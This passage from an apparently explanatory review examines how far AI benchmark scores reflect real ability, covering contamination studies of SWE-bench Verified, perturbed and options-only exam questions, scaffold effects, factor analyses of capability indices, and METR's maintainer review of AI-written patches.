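The most direct way to measure how much contamination inflates a score is to drop the contaminated tasks and recalculate. Companies rarely disclose their training data, so in *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) infer which tasks are contaminated. Training sets for code models usually include a recent copy of each project. If a fix was still in the project at the model's cutoff (the date its training data end), the model has probably seen it. Wu and colleagues first test whether a model has seen a project by having it complete snippets that end in rare words. They then check whether the fix was still in the project at the cutoff. They tested the method on three models with known training data. Given one contaminated task and one clean task, it identified the contaminated one about nine times out of ten.

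For most of the leading systems of October 2025, only 174 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified counted as clean. The best system solved 78.8% of all tasks and 74.7% of the clean ones. The top ten systems' scores were 5% to 12% lower, in relative terms, on the clean tasks than on the full set.

Part of this modest drop comes from a different mix of task difficulties, not from memory. Tasks that take a developer one to four hours make up 8% of the full benchmark but 14% of the clean tasks. Weighting the best system's results on clean tasks by the original mix gives a score of 77.6%, about one point below its original score. Wu and colleagues emphasise that scores on the one-to-four-hour tasks fell by more than a fifth. The best system solved 19 of the 42 such tasks in the full benchmark and 9 of the 25 in the clean set, about two fewer than expected from its original success rate.

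Older models lost much more. The best result with GPT-4 fell from 22.4% to 12.9%, and the same reweighting raises the second figure only to about 15%. Wu and colleagues take the shrinking losses as a sign that newer models generalise better, and conclude that the benchmark still reflects real progress despite contamination. The shrinking losses also fit the formula above, since memory adds little to the score of a model that could solve most of the tasks anyway.

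The method could err in either direction. It counts a task as clean when the fix had disappeared from the project or changed a lot, and code that programmers keep rewriting may be unusually difficult. A model may also have seen a "clean" fix in an older copy of the project or in a discussion of the issue. Having seen a fix doesn't guarantee success, either. All of the top ten systems failed 30 tasks whose fixes they had probably seen, and in 16 of these they usually failed because they edited the wrong place.

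### Fresh tasks

Researchers can also use tasks that didn't exist when the model was trained. In *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) built a system that continually collects new Python issues from GitHub and records their dates. They ran seven open models five times each, in the same simple scaffold, on SWE-bench Verified and on issues from March and April 2025.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Fresh tasks |
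|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 39.7% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 35.2% | 21.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.0% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.3% | 9.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.8% | 5.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 4.9% | 3.2% |

Every score fell, and the two DeepSeek models lost the most points. Contamination may not explain the whole drop, because the two benchmarks also screened their tasks differently. Human reviewers had removed unclear and unfair tasks from Verified, while SWE-rebench relies on a language model to assess quality. The model's labels for whether a task's tests were fair matched human labels only 67% of the time. Badertdinov and colleagues acknowledge that some of their tasks may be impossible to solve from the issue alone, which would lower every model's score. Comparing the fresh tasks with older ones collected by the same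 system would help separate difficulty from contamination.

The ranking changed much less than the percentages. Of the 21 possible pairs of models, 19 are in the same order on both sets of tasks, and the two reversals involve differences of one point or less on the fresh tasks. ImageNet rankings had carried over to other photographs in much the same way. The old benchmark was a sound basis for choosing between these seven models, but it overstated how many new issues DeepSeek would fix by nearly a factor of two.

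### The same tasks in disguise

Disguising an old task avoids much of the uncertainty about difficulty, because the bug stays the same. Chen, Yang and colleagues changed the tasks in SWE-bench Verified in four ways. They reworded the issue, renamed the project's files, classes and functions, reordered the code within files, and rewrote the code around the bug without changing its behavior. Django's QuerySet class, for example, might become LedgerSuite. Software translated between the new names and the old ones, so the original tests could still grade the result.

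| Model | Original | Renaming only | All four changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | – | 42.3% |

Gemini's drop of 14.4 points is the largest, but the researchers tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. On the full benchmark, the drops range from 6.0 to 11.2 points. Renaming caused most of the decline. Rewording the issue did not change two models' scores and lowered the third's by 2 points, so the models were not simply matching the text of a familiar question.

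But renaming also removes useful information. The name QuerySet gives a reader some idea of what the class does, while LedgerSuite is misleading, so even a person who had never heard of Django would find the disguised version harder. To check for this effect, Chen, Yang and colleagues disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of the 110 tasks (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. If its score had fallen by the same proportion as on Verified, it would have solved four or five fewer with the disguise.

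That is the right kind of control, and its result points to familiarity. But it covered only one model, and the few new tasks that the model could solve may have been easy enough to solve under any renaming. The step counts are also useful evidence. With the disguise, GPT-5.4-mini took 76% more steps on Verified but only 8% more on the new tasks. In one Django task, it took 217 steps instead of 37 to arrive at the same patch.

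Whether this familiarity should count depends on what the score is for. Someone who maintains Django benefits from a model that knows Django, so the ordinary score is more relevant to them. A company with private code that no model has seen would learn more from the disguised score.

### Exam questions with changed or missing parts

Exam questions are easier to alter than software. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, into templates with interchangeable names and numbers. Every model they tested scored lower when only the numbers changed. Adding a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer cut performance by up to 65%. In one problem about how many kiwis a boy picks over three days, some models wrongly subtracted five kiwis that were described as smaller than average.

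Changing the numbers can make the arithmetic harder, so a small drop in score doesn't prove that a model had memorised the original. The mistake of subtracting the kiwis is more revealing, because the calculation is no harder than before. But these results come from 2024 models and may not hold for current ones. The steady performance of gpt-6.1-sol with coded file names shows that a newer model may handle a change that an older one couldn't.

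*Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar experiment with well-known school-level problems in Chinese. The experiment changed a condition slightly, so that the familiar solution no longer applied. Leading models lost more than 50% of their performance, and neither extra instructions nor worked examples fixed this. The models may have recited the familiar solution, or they may have taken the odd condition for a typing error and answered the question they thought the user meant to ask. Answering the presumed question loses marks in an exam but may be welcome in a conversation, and the paper warns that a remedy shouldn't make models too strict about typing errors.

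*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on intact and damaged versions of 100 multiple-choice questions. In the control condition, one copy of a model passed the full question to a second copy, which answered it. In the other conditions, one or more copies deleted parts of the question, rewrote it and added irrelevant material, and the answering copy saw only their combined output. Several models sometimes did better on the damaged questions than in the control condition, even though the damage should have made the questions harder. Song and colleagues suspect that the fragments triggered recall of the original questions.

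The gains could have more ordinary explanations. Several rewrites together can restore details that each one left out, and a model that rewrites a question may clarify it or solve part of it. With 100 questions, a score of 80% has a standard error of 4 points, and testing several numbers of rewriters makes it more likely that one will beat the control by chance. The method would be more convincing if the researchers repeated it on newly written questions and the gains disappeared.

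Researchers can make an even more drastic change to multiple-choice tests by removing the question. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, showed four models only the answer options from three tests, including MMLU. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and test, the model scored higher than it would have by always choosing the most common answer letter. The largest gap was 33 percentage points, so the options must contain clues to the correct answer.

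The researchers found no evidence that memorisation alone explained the results. The models could sometimes work out roughly what the missing question was. For example, the MMLU question about counting the numbers from 25 to 100 has the options 75, 76, 22 and 23, and a reader who sees only those can guess that the question involves an off-by-one trap. Guessing the question is a form of reasoning, but not the kind that a biology or law exam is meant to measure.

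The options-only score is a better baseline than the 25% expected from blind guessing. If a model gets 45% without the questions, a score of 50% with them is weak evidence that it knows the subject. But subtracting the options-only score from the ordinary score doesn't measure the model's knowledge, because a model that can exploit clues in the options may not need them once it sees the question.

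### Changing the scaffold

The changes so far affect the tasks, but testers can also keep the tasks and the model the same and replace the software around the model. On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold, the computing environment and the token limits of its SWE-bench Verified tests, then reran key models, which had not themselves changed. According to its page for the benchmark, performance improved "significantly", but Epoch doesn't give the scores from before and after the upgrade there. Because Epoch changed several things together, the improvement can't be credited to the scaffold alone.

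The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, also found that GPT-5.4 models did better on SWE-bench Pro in OpenAI's own Codex scaffold than in one that offers only a command line (*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*). Wu and colleagues collected results that allow a rough estimate of the scaffold's effect on SWE-bench Verified. Six of the top ten systems used the same model, Claude 4 Sonnet, and solved between 70.4% and 76.8% of the 500 tasks. Replacing Claude 4 Sonnet with GPT-5 in one of those scaffolds, OpenHands, raised the score by only 1.4 points.

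Epoch AI wrote in its review of the benchmark that the scaffold determines performance as much as the model's raw capabilities. That was true of GPT-4, whose score on SWE-bench Lite rose about tenfold with a better scaffold. The claim looks too strong for the leading systems of 2025, because good scaffolds differed by 6 points, while scores had risen more than 50 points since the best result with GPT-4. The spread among all scaffolds is probably wider, since poor ones don't make the top ten.

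Improving the scaffold is a legitimate way to raise a score. A system that lets a model search files and run tests really can fix more bugs, and a customer who buys that system should want to know its score. People go wrong when they credit the gain to the model or expect it to carry over to other work. Badertdinov and colleagues note that developers often tune scaffolds on SWE-bench tasks, so part of the gain may be specific to the benchmark. Some systems also make several attempts at each task and submit the best.

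Giving every model the same plain scaffold makes the comparison more even, but not perfectly fair. SWE-rebench has all models write their commands as ordinary text, including those trained to use a dedicated tool-calling format. A model that depends on that format may score lower than it would in normal use.

Some details of a set-up matter much less. Epoch estimates that leaving out its 16 excluded tasks would have changed GPT-5 mini's score on another leaderboard only from 59.9% to 59.8%. The February upgrade mattered more. A graph combining Epoch's results from before and after the upgrade would show a jump that partly reflected Epoch's own engineering, and Epoch's default graph now omits the earlier results.

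## Statistical studies of whether benchmarks share one underlying ability

A model's rank on one benchmark is a fairly good guide to its rank on another, and this is the strongest reason to think that broad scores measure something broad. Unfair tests, memorized fixes and well-tuned scaffolds are each a reason to distrust a particular score, but these problems differ from one benchmark to the next. If they accounted for most of the difference between models, rank on one benchmark would be a poor guide to rank on another.

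### How closely benchmarks agree

Epoch AI compared how models rank on 17 benchmarks, two at a time. The median rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.73. At that correlation, if scores follow a bell curve, whichever of two randomly chosen models scores higher on one benchmark also scores higher on the other about 77% of the time.

Epoch also sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and everything else. The median correlation was 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories. (In its notes on the analysis, Epoch counts 15 benchmarks and reverses these two figures, apparently by mistake.) By the same bell-curve calculation, the better model on one benchmark is also better on a second about 80% of the time if the two benchmarks share a category, and 75% if they don't.

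The small gap between those figures makes it harder to claim that a benchmark measures a specific ability. Kearns points out that if a mathematics benchmark correlates no better with another mathematics benchmark than with a history quiz, there is no statistical evidence for a separate mathematical ability. Epoch's categories show only a little separation, so a high mathematics score is almost as good a sign of coding ability as of skill at other mathematics tests.

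Epoch warns that the exact figures depend on which models were run on each benchmark, and some pairs of benchmarks may have only five models in common. The range of release dates also matters. METR's tests cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any benchmark would rank those two in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, which are much closer in ability, so its rankings can more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

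### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch combines the benchmarks into one number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it draws on 41 benchmarks, but no model has to take them all. The method comes from item response theory, which exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

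C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty level. A model scores 50% when C equals D. Epoch estimates all three together from the table of scores, without using release dates, developers or computing power.

An invented example shows how the formula can predict a model's score on a benchmark it never took. Suppose every slope is 0.1 and an old model with an index of 130 scores 50% on benchmark A. That makes A's difficulty 130. A new model scores 88% on A, which puts its index at 150. The new model also scores 50% on a harder benchmark, B, so B's difficulty is 150. The formula predicts that the old model, which never took B, would score about 12% on it.

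Scores rise much more steeply with capability on some benchmarks than on others. Epoch compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML and ARC-AGI (the first of Chollet's puzzle tests). As a model's capability index goes from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. In an average of raw scores, the rise on ARC-AGI would count more than twice as much, although the same gain in capability produced both.

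The scale is arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between models are meaningful. Epoch AI's *FAQ* compares the index to an IQ test and says it gives more weight to benchmarks "that carry the most signal". Those weights reflect statistical usefulness, so they don't show how much each kind of work should count. Epoch also warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very good in its field, and that developers can raise their models' scores by optimising for the benchmarks in the index.

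Because the formula has only one C for each model, it would produce a ranking even if models had a dozen unrelated abilities. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, says that a single number "of course" can't cleanly capture a model's capabilities. The paper therefore checks how far actual scores differ from the formula's predictions. Using 1,324 scores from 179 models, it found that the formula accounted for an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40.

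The prediction errors differed between developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, a test that involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimise for different things.

### Predicting results on other tests

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) provides a check on Epoch's index by building a capability measure from a different set of benchmarks. Across 118 model versions, the two measures correlate at 0.95. The choice of benchmarks evidently doesn't matter much when there are many of them and the models vary widely.

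Ho and colleagues also used the index to predict METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete at a given success rate. They fitted the relation on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest, where it accounted for 85% of the variation. Scores on GPQA Diamond alone accounted for 75%, and the median for 18 individual benchmarks was 62%. A few benchmarks predicted time horizons better than the index, but each covered at most 13 models. SWE-bench Verified predicted them worse than guessing the average. The index is therefore a better guide than SWE-bench Verified to how long a task a model can handle, even though METR's tasks also involve a lot of programming.

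Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) ran the most demanding of these checks in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*. They tested 65 models on 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. They used 55 of the models to learn how the tasks relate and treated the other ten as new. After a new model had answered 16 well-chosen questions, their method predicted its scores on 112 tasks it hadn't attempted, with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. They repeated this with 20 random splits of the models.

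This is impressive evidence that scores on some tasks help predict scores on others. However, part of the accuracy comes from knowing how hard each task was for the 55 earlier models, so even a method with no information about the new model would be somewhat accurate. The 163 tasks also come from only 27 benchmarks, and Krumdick and colleagues divided the tasks at random, so the method may have predicted a new model's score on one part of a benchmark using its answers to questions from another part. The main analysis left out reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, though a preliminary check suggested that the results apply to them too.

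A method that uses one general ability plus three additional ones predicted better overall than a version with a single ability, but the two did about equally well when given fewer than 32 preselected questions. So 16 such questions mostly measure a model's general ability.

### Components and factors

Two statistical methods use such patterns to estimate how many abilities the benchmarks measure. The simpler one is principal component analysis. With two benchmarks, a chart can show each model as a dot, with its coding score on the horizontal axis and its mathematics score on the vertical axis. If the two scores rise together, the dots form a long, thin diagonal cloud. A model's position along the length of the cloud is its first principal component, and its position across the width is its second. With 40 benchmarks the chart would need 40 axes, but the idea is the same. The first component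 is the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as one number can. The second captures as much as possible of the rest.

Factor analysis starts from an assumption about where scores come from:

score = loading × general factor + specific factor + error

The general factor is an ability that affects every benchmark, and the loading is how strongly a given benchmark depends on it. The specific factor covers whatever else helps on that benchmark, and the error is chance. Suppose a model's general factor is 1.5 standard deviations above the average model's, and a coding benchmark has a loading of 0.8. The general factor then contributes 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 to the model's score. Heavy training on code adds 0.4 through the specific factor, and an unlucky run subtracts 0.1 as error, so the model scores 1.5 standard deviations above average.

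Researchers can't observe these parts separately, so they infer them from the correlations between benchmark scores. If two benchmarks have loadings of 0.8 and 0.9 on the same factor and share nothing else, their scores should correlate at 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Researchers look for the loadings that reproduce all the observed correlations as closely as possible. If one factor can't reproduce them well enough, they add another.

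Kearns explains that principal component analysis, by contrast, has no term for error. If a benchmark's odd formatting lowers some models' scores, that effect becomes part of the components. Neither method can identify the cause of a correlation. The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a general factor for human intelligence in 1904 because scores on different mental tests were correlated. Psychologists still disagree about whether that factor corresponds to anything in the mind.

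### One ability, or many that improve together

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the data behind the index. The first component accounts for about half of the variation. Its weights are positive and similar in size across very different benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified and several mathematics tests. Epoch had to fill in missing scores from those of similar models, which may have made the pattern look somewhat tidier than it is.

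The second component is barely distinguishable from noise but easy to interpret. Its largest positive weights are on tests in which a model acts as an agent, for example by doing office work or operating a computer. It has negative weights on tests of video and vision and on the hardest mathematics problems. The post's author showed the weights to a colleague, who replied, "it's Claude". The five models that score highest on this component are all Claude models, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI.

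Epoch suggests two explanations for the dominant first component, and both would produce much the same scores. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities that each require their own work, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all.

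It is easy to construct a contingent world with perfect correlations. Say that a company has one team working on translation and another working on circuit diagrams. They share no data or methods, and both make steady progress:

| Release | Translation | Circuit diagrams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 60% | 40% |
| 4 | 70% | 55% |
| 5 | 80% | 70% |

The correlation between translation and diagram scores is exactly 1, and a single component accounts for all the variation. Yet if the company disbanded the diagram team, translation scores would keep rising. Now suppose each release comes in four versions, covering every combination of scores two points above or below the table's figures for translation and diagrams. Within a release, the correlation is 0, so a model's translation score doesn't help predict its diagram score. Across all 20 models, the correlation is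 still 0.99.

Epoch's author sees the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. AI has produced clear examples of both worlds. AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go but could do nothing else. Early large language models overtook specialised systems on a range of language tasks by learning to predict text.

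The difference matters most to people with unusual tasks. A model with a high index will probably do well on things that developers routinely work on, whether or not the index reflects a deep general ability. For a task that nobody has trained models for, a high index is a good reason to expect success only if the index does reflect such an ability.

### How much of the factor is model size

Model size could explain the general factor, because larger models, which have more adjustable numbers called parameters, tend to do better at most things. Kearns tested this with 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely available models. The scores came from 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles that range from detecting sarcasm to tracking objects as people swap them.

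An ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the puzzles share. Model size explained 47% of the differences between models on this factor, although size was not an input to the analysis. Kearns concludes that the supposed general ability is a stand-in for size.

Another of Kearns's results suggests that this conclusion goes too far. When Kearns removed the effect of model size from each puzzle's scores, the average correlation between puzzles fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so three quarters of it remained. Some of the remaining correlation may still reflect the amount of training text, which can differ greatly between models with the same number of parameters.

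An ability can be real even if it is correlated with model size. People with more muscle are generally stronger, for example, but strength is still a real ability. If larger models are better at reasoning, a factor that measured reasoning perfectly would also correlate with size.

Kearns proposes a statistical model that separates an AI system's size from its abilities. Size influences several abilities, which in turn produce the scores, with room for error at each step. Scores can rise along an S-shaped curve as ability grows. The model yields three main factors rather than one dominant one, and they account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The first relates mostly to simple counting and reading formulas, the second to tasks such as sarcasm and logical deduction, and the third to multi-step puzzles.

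But when Kearns used the S-shaped curve and left size out, the shares were almost identical, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The curve therefore split the dominant factor, and including size had almost no effect. The new factors can also correlate with one another, so they may share a general factor.

Including size did improve the score on a standard measure of fit that penalises complexity. Kearns's model also had smaller prediction errors on 12 of 19 puzzles than an earlier method based on principal components, but that advantage could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). Kearns sensibly separates size from ability, but these results do not show that the general factor disappears.

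### Six structures for the same answers

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed over 4,000 models from the same leaderboard. They used all six of its benchmarks and looked at answers to individual questions. They compared six possible arrangements of abilities, each of which predicts a different pattern of correlations:

| Structure | Assumption | Misfit (lower is better) | Prediction (higher is better) |
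|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | One ability per benchmark, all unrelated | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | A single ability behind every answer | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Hierarchical | One ability per benchmark, each partly due to a general one | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Correlated factors | One ability per benchmark, free to correlate | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | A general ability, plus an unrelated one per benchmark | 0.05 | 0.95 |
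| Correlated bifactor | The same, but the benchmark abilities can correlate | 0.04 | 0.77 |

Misfit measures how badly a structure reproduces the correlations between questions. Prediction is measured on answers the researchers held back, as the chance that the structure gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5. The two structures with freely correlating factors reproduce the correlations well but predict poorly, which is typical of models that have fitted noise in the data.

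Hardy and colleagues chose the bifactor structure, the earlier equation with one specific factor for each benchmark. It combines low misfit with good prediction, but the hierarchical structure does almost as well. A structure with six unrelated abilities predicts held-back answers equally well, but it can't explain why the benchmarks correlate. The table is good evidence that scores contain both something general and something specific to each benchmark, but weaker evidence for the bifactor structure in particular.

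None of the six structures accounted for all the relationships between questions. Some pairs remained related after Hardy and colleagues had allowed for the general and specific abilities, perhaps because they share a format or a quirk of scoring. When the researchers shuffled the questions at random among the benchmarks, the more flexible structures still fitted well. A benchmark's name is therefore only a partial guide to which of its questions belong together.

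The usual error bars treat questions as independent, so these leftover correlations make a score less precise than it looks. If every pair among ten questions has a leftover correlation of 0.2, the ten give only about as much information as 3.6 independent questions, since 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 3.6.

Hardy and colleagues also examined how scores change with model size. The reliability of this slope was 0.53 for raw scores and 0.97 for the general factor. This reliability compares the average gain from a tenfold increase in size with how much that gain varies between settings. It does not measure how reliable the scores themselves are. If the average gain in raw scores were 10 points, a reliability of 0.53 would mean a standard deviation of about 9.5 points, so a model ten times larger might gain nothing in one setting and 20 points in another. With a reliability of 0.97, the gain would typically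 range from about 8 to 12 points.

Hardy and colleagues note that the two figures cover different sources of variation, so they aren't directly interchangeable. This makes the contrast between them less dramatic than it appears. The largest source of instability in raw scores was that some benchmarks respond to model size more than others do. There is only one general factor, so it can't vary in that way. Still, size is strongly and consistently related to the general factor, and almost unrelated to most of the specific ones. The main exception was MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, whose specific factor also grew with size. This fits the idea that larger models store more facts.

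Hardy and colleagues ranked the models by the general factor and found that this ranking correlated at 0.86 with the leaderboard's own ranking by average score. About 90% of the models in the leaderboard's top tenth stayed in the top tenth, but only one of the roughly 40 models in its top 1% stayed in the top 1%. A leaderboard of this kind can therefore separate strong models from weak ones, but it is nearly useless for picking the best. Models at the very top have similar scores, so luck or training aimed at one benchmark can easily decide their order.

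The same analysis offers some evidence about the deep and contingent worlds. Some models use a chat template, a sign that they were trained to follow instructions. Their specific factor on IFEval, a test of whether a model obeys exact instructions, was 1.8 units higher, while their general factor was slightly lower. For comparison, a tenfold increase in size raised the general factor by about one unit. Developers can evidently produce a large gain on one benchmark without making a model better overall. On MuSR, which tests reasoning about short stories, these models did worse than their general ability would suggest, though that estimate was less stable.

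### Why researchers count different numbers of factors

Published estimates of the number of underlying factors range from one to seven. Kearns summarises three earlier studies, by Burnell and colleagues (2023), Ruan and colleagues (2024) and Ilić and Gignac (2024). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) is a more recent study.

| Study | Models | Tests | Factors or components | Share of the largest |
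|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 34 language tasks | 3 | 33% of shared variation |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 benchmarks | 3 | about 80% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 tests, mostly from MMLU | 2 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 1 | 75% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 parts of one benchmark | 5 | 72% of shared variation |
| Hardy and colleagues | over 4,000 | questions from 6 benchmarks | 7 | not given |

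The results differ partly because the studies include different models. When a collection runs from tiny models to enormous ones, the gap in overall strength outweighs other differences, and one factor explains most of the variation in scores. Differences in training show up more clearly among models of similar strength. The number of models can also be misleading, because many of the thousands on the Open LLM Leaderboard are modified copies of a few originals. A sample of 4,000 entries therefore contains far less independent evidence than 4,000 separately trained models would.

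The number of factors a study finds also depends on which tests it includes. Ten text-based benchmarks are likely to produce fewer factors than a collection that includes video and computer use, because a factor can appear only if several tests depend on it. Analysing whole benchmarks instead of single tasks raises the correlations, because averaging over many tasks cancels out what is peculiar to each one. If any two tasks correlate at only 0.3, the total score on 50 of them will correlate at 0.96 with the total on another 50. This is probably why the single dimension in the Harbor study accounted for about twice as much of the variation across benchmarks as across individual tasks. For predicting whether a model will manage a particular task, correlations between tasks are therefore more relevant than correlations between benchmark totals.

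The statistical method can change whether benchmarks appear to share one ability, even when the models and tests stay the same. Kearns's dominant factor split into two of similar size when the analysis used an S-shaped curve. Researchers must also decide how many factors to keep, usually by comparing their data with random numbers, and a small factor may be kept or dropped.

Benchmark scores may also correlate because newer models do better on everything. To adjust for this, Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, subtracted from each score the part that the model's release date would predict. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%. If that is right, much of the agreement is not simply due to improvement over time.

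The paper contains several inconsistencies, however. A share of 90% across five benchmarks with nearly equal weights implies an average correlation of almost 0.88, not the reported 0.82. Krakauer also reports 28 correlations among six benchmarks, which form only 15 pairs, and seems to have confused them with a second set of eight. The text gives 0.42 as the lowest correlation in the larger set, while a chart of the smaller set shows 0.04 between a coding test and MMLU-Pro. The two figures for scores without the time trend, 0.71 and 77%, are consistent. The evidence for the "fall" in the title is much weaker, because it depends on a final period with only four models.

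### Unusual tests

An Epoch article suggests a way to check whether the general factor reflects one underlying ability or just what developers chose to train for. Someone could give models an unusual test that their developers had not prepared for, and see whether the results follow the general factor. This is hard to do because outsiders don't know what the models saw in training.

Haznitrama and colleagues came close to this experiment. They adapted three tests that psychologists use on people: visual pattern puzzles, a search for tokens hidden in boxes, and a card-sorting game whose rule changes without warning. Ten models took all three. The models' combined scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average scores on 11 ordinary benchmarks, as expected if the general factor extends to unfamiliar tasks. With only ten models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.97. The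 original tests are also decades old, so the models' training data probably included descriptions of them.

The exception in the battery was the pattern puzzles shown as images. Models' scores on them had a correlation of only 0.09 with their scores on the ordinary benchmarks, although with so few models the true correlation could be much higher. Models also had trouble with images in the box search. On one version, GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 from the picture alone and 0.99 when the researchers added a written description, which contained no new information. People did about equally well with pictures and text in that test. These models were from 2025, and newer ones may read images better, but readers would have seen little sign of the problem in an average dominated by text-based benchmarks.

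## Comparisons of scores with results outside the test

Benchmarks can agree with one another and still all fail to measure what people want from a model. A programmer wants code that the project can keep, and someone with a sudden headache wants to know whether to call an ambulance. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) argues that researchers rarely check benchmarks against such outcomes, and that systems with strong scores are often less useful than expected. The few studies that have checked report more mixed results.

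A model with a high score can still produce poor results outside the test for several reasons. The model may lack an ability that the job requires. It may have the ability but get only one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer revises a patch after review. The person using the model may leave out an important fact or ignore a good answer. Or the people who judge the result may expect more than the test checks, such as code that others can read.

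### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

In March 2026, METR published a study in which four maintainers reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest, which together supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The main analysis covers only patches that had passed the hidden tests. For each one, the maintainers decided whether they would merge it or ask for changes.

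METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a patch. This precaution matters because reviewers treat the two differently. In a survey described in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers rated how willing they would be to accept, without further explanation, a change that had passed its automated checks. For changes that only reorganise code, 146 reviewers rated the AI-written version lower than the human one, and 21 rated it higher.

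Maintainers can also disagree about good patches. METR therefore mixed in 47 original human patches that the projects had merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divides every model's merge rate by this baseline. If the maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of the tasks, its adjusted rate is 0.34 ÷ 0.68 = 50%.

After this adjustment, merge rates were on average 24.2 percentage points lower than the automated scores, compared with 34.9 points lower without it. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks and that the maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% with the adjustment.

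The adjustment assumes that a patch worth merging has a 68% chance of acceptance, whoever wrote it, and that a bad patch is never accepted. The 68% baseline is also imprecise because it comes from only 47 human patches. Its 95% interval runs from roughly 55% to 81%, and METR's error bars leave this uncertainty out. Over that range, the adjusted gap would vary from about 16 to 30 points, so there is clearly a gap, but 24 points is a rough estimate of its size. The gap also differed between projects, from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest.

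Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches: the patch didn't properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or the code was poor, for example long-winded or inconsistent with the project's conventions. The hidden tests missed the first two kinds of failure, which reflect a lack of ability, and never assessed code quality. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on almost the same number of tasks in the sample (61 and 63), but GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse, a difference the pass rates don't show. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the merge rate hardly rose, although many patches went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality.

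METR also converted the results into time horizons at a 50% success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes when the tests graded its work and 8 minutes when the maintainers did. METR considers the large difference well supported, but the exact values are unstable because most SWE-bench Verified tasks are short.

It is much less clear whether the gap is growing, and METR calls the evidence weak. Automated scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than merge rates, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and in scikit-learn merge rates rose faster than scores.

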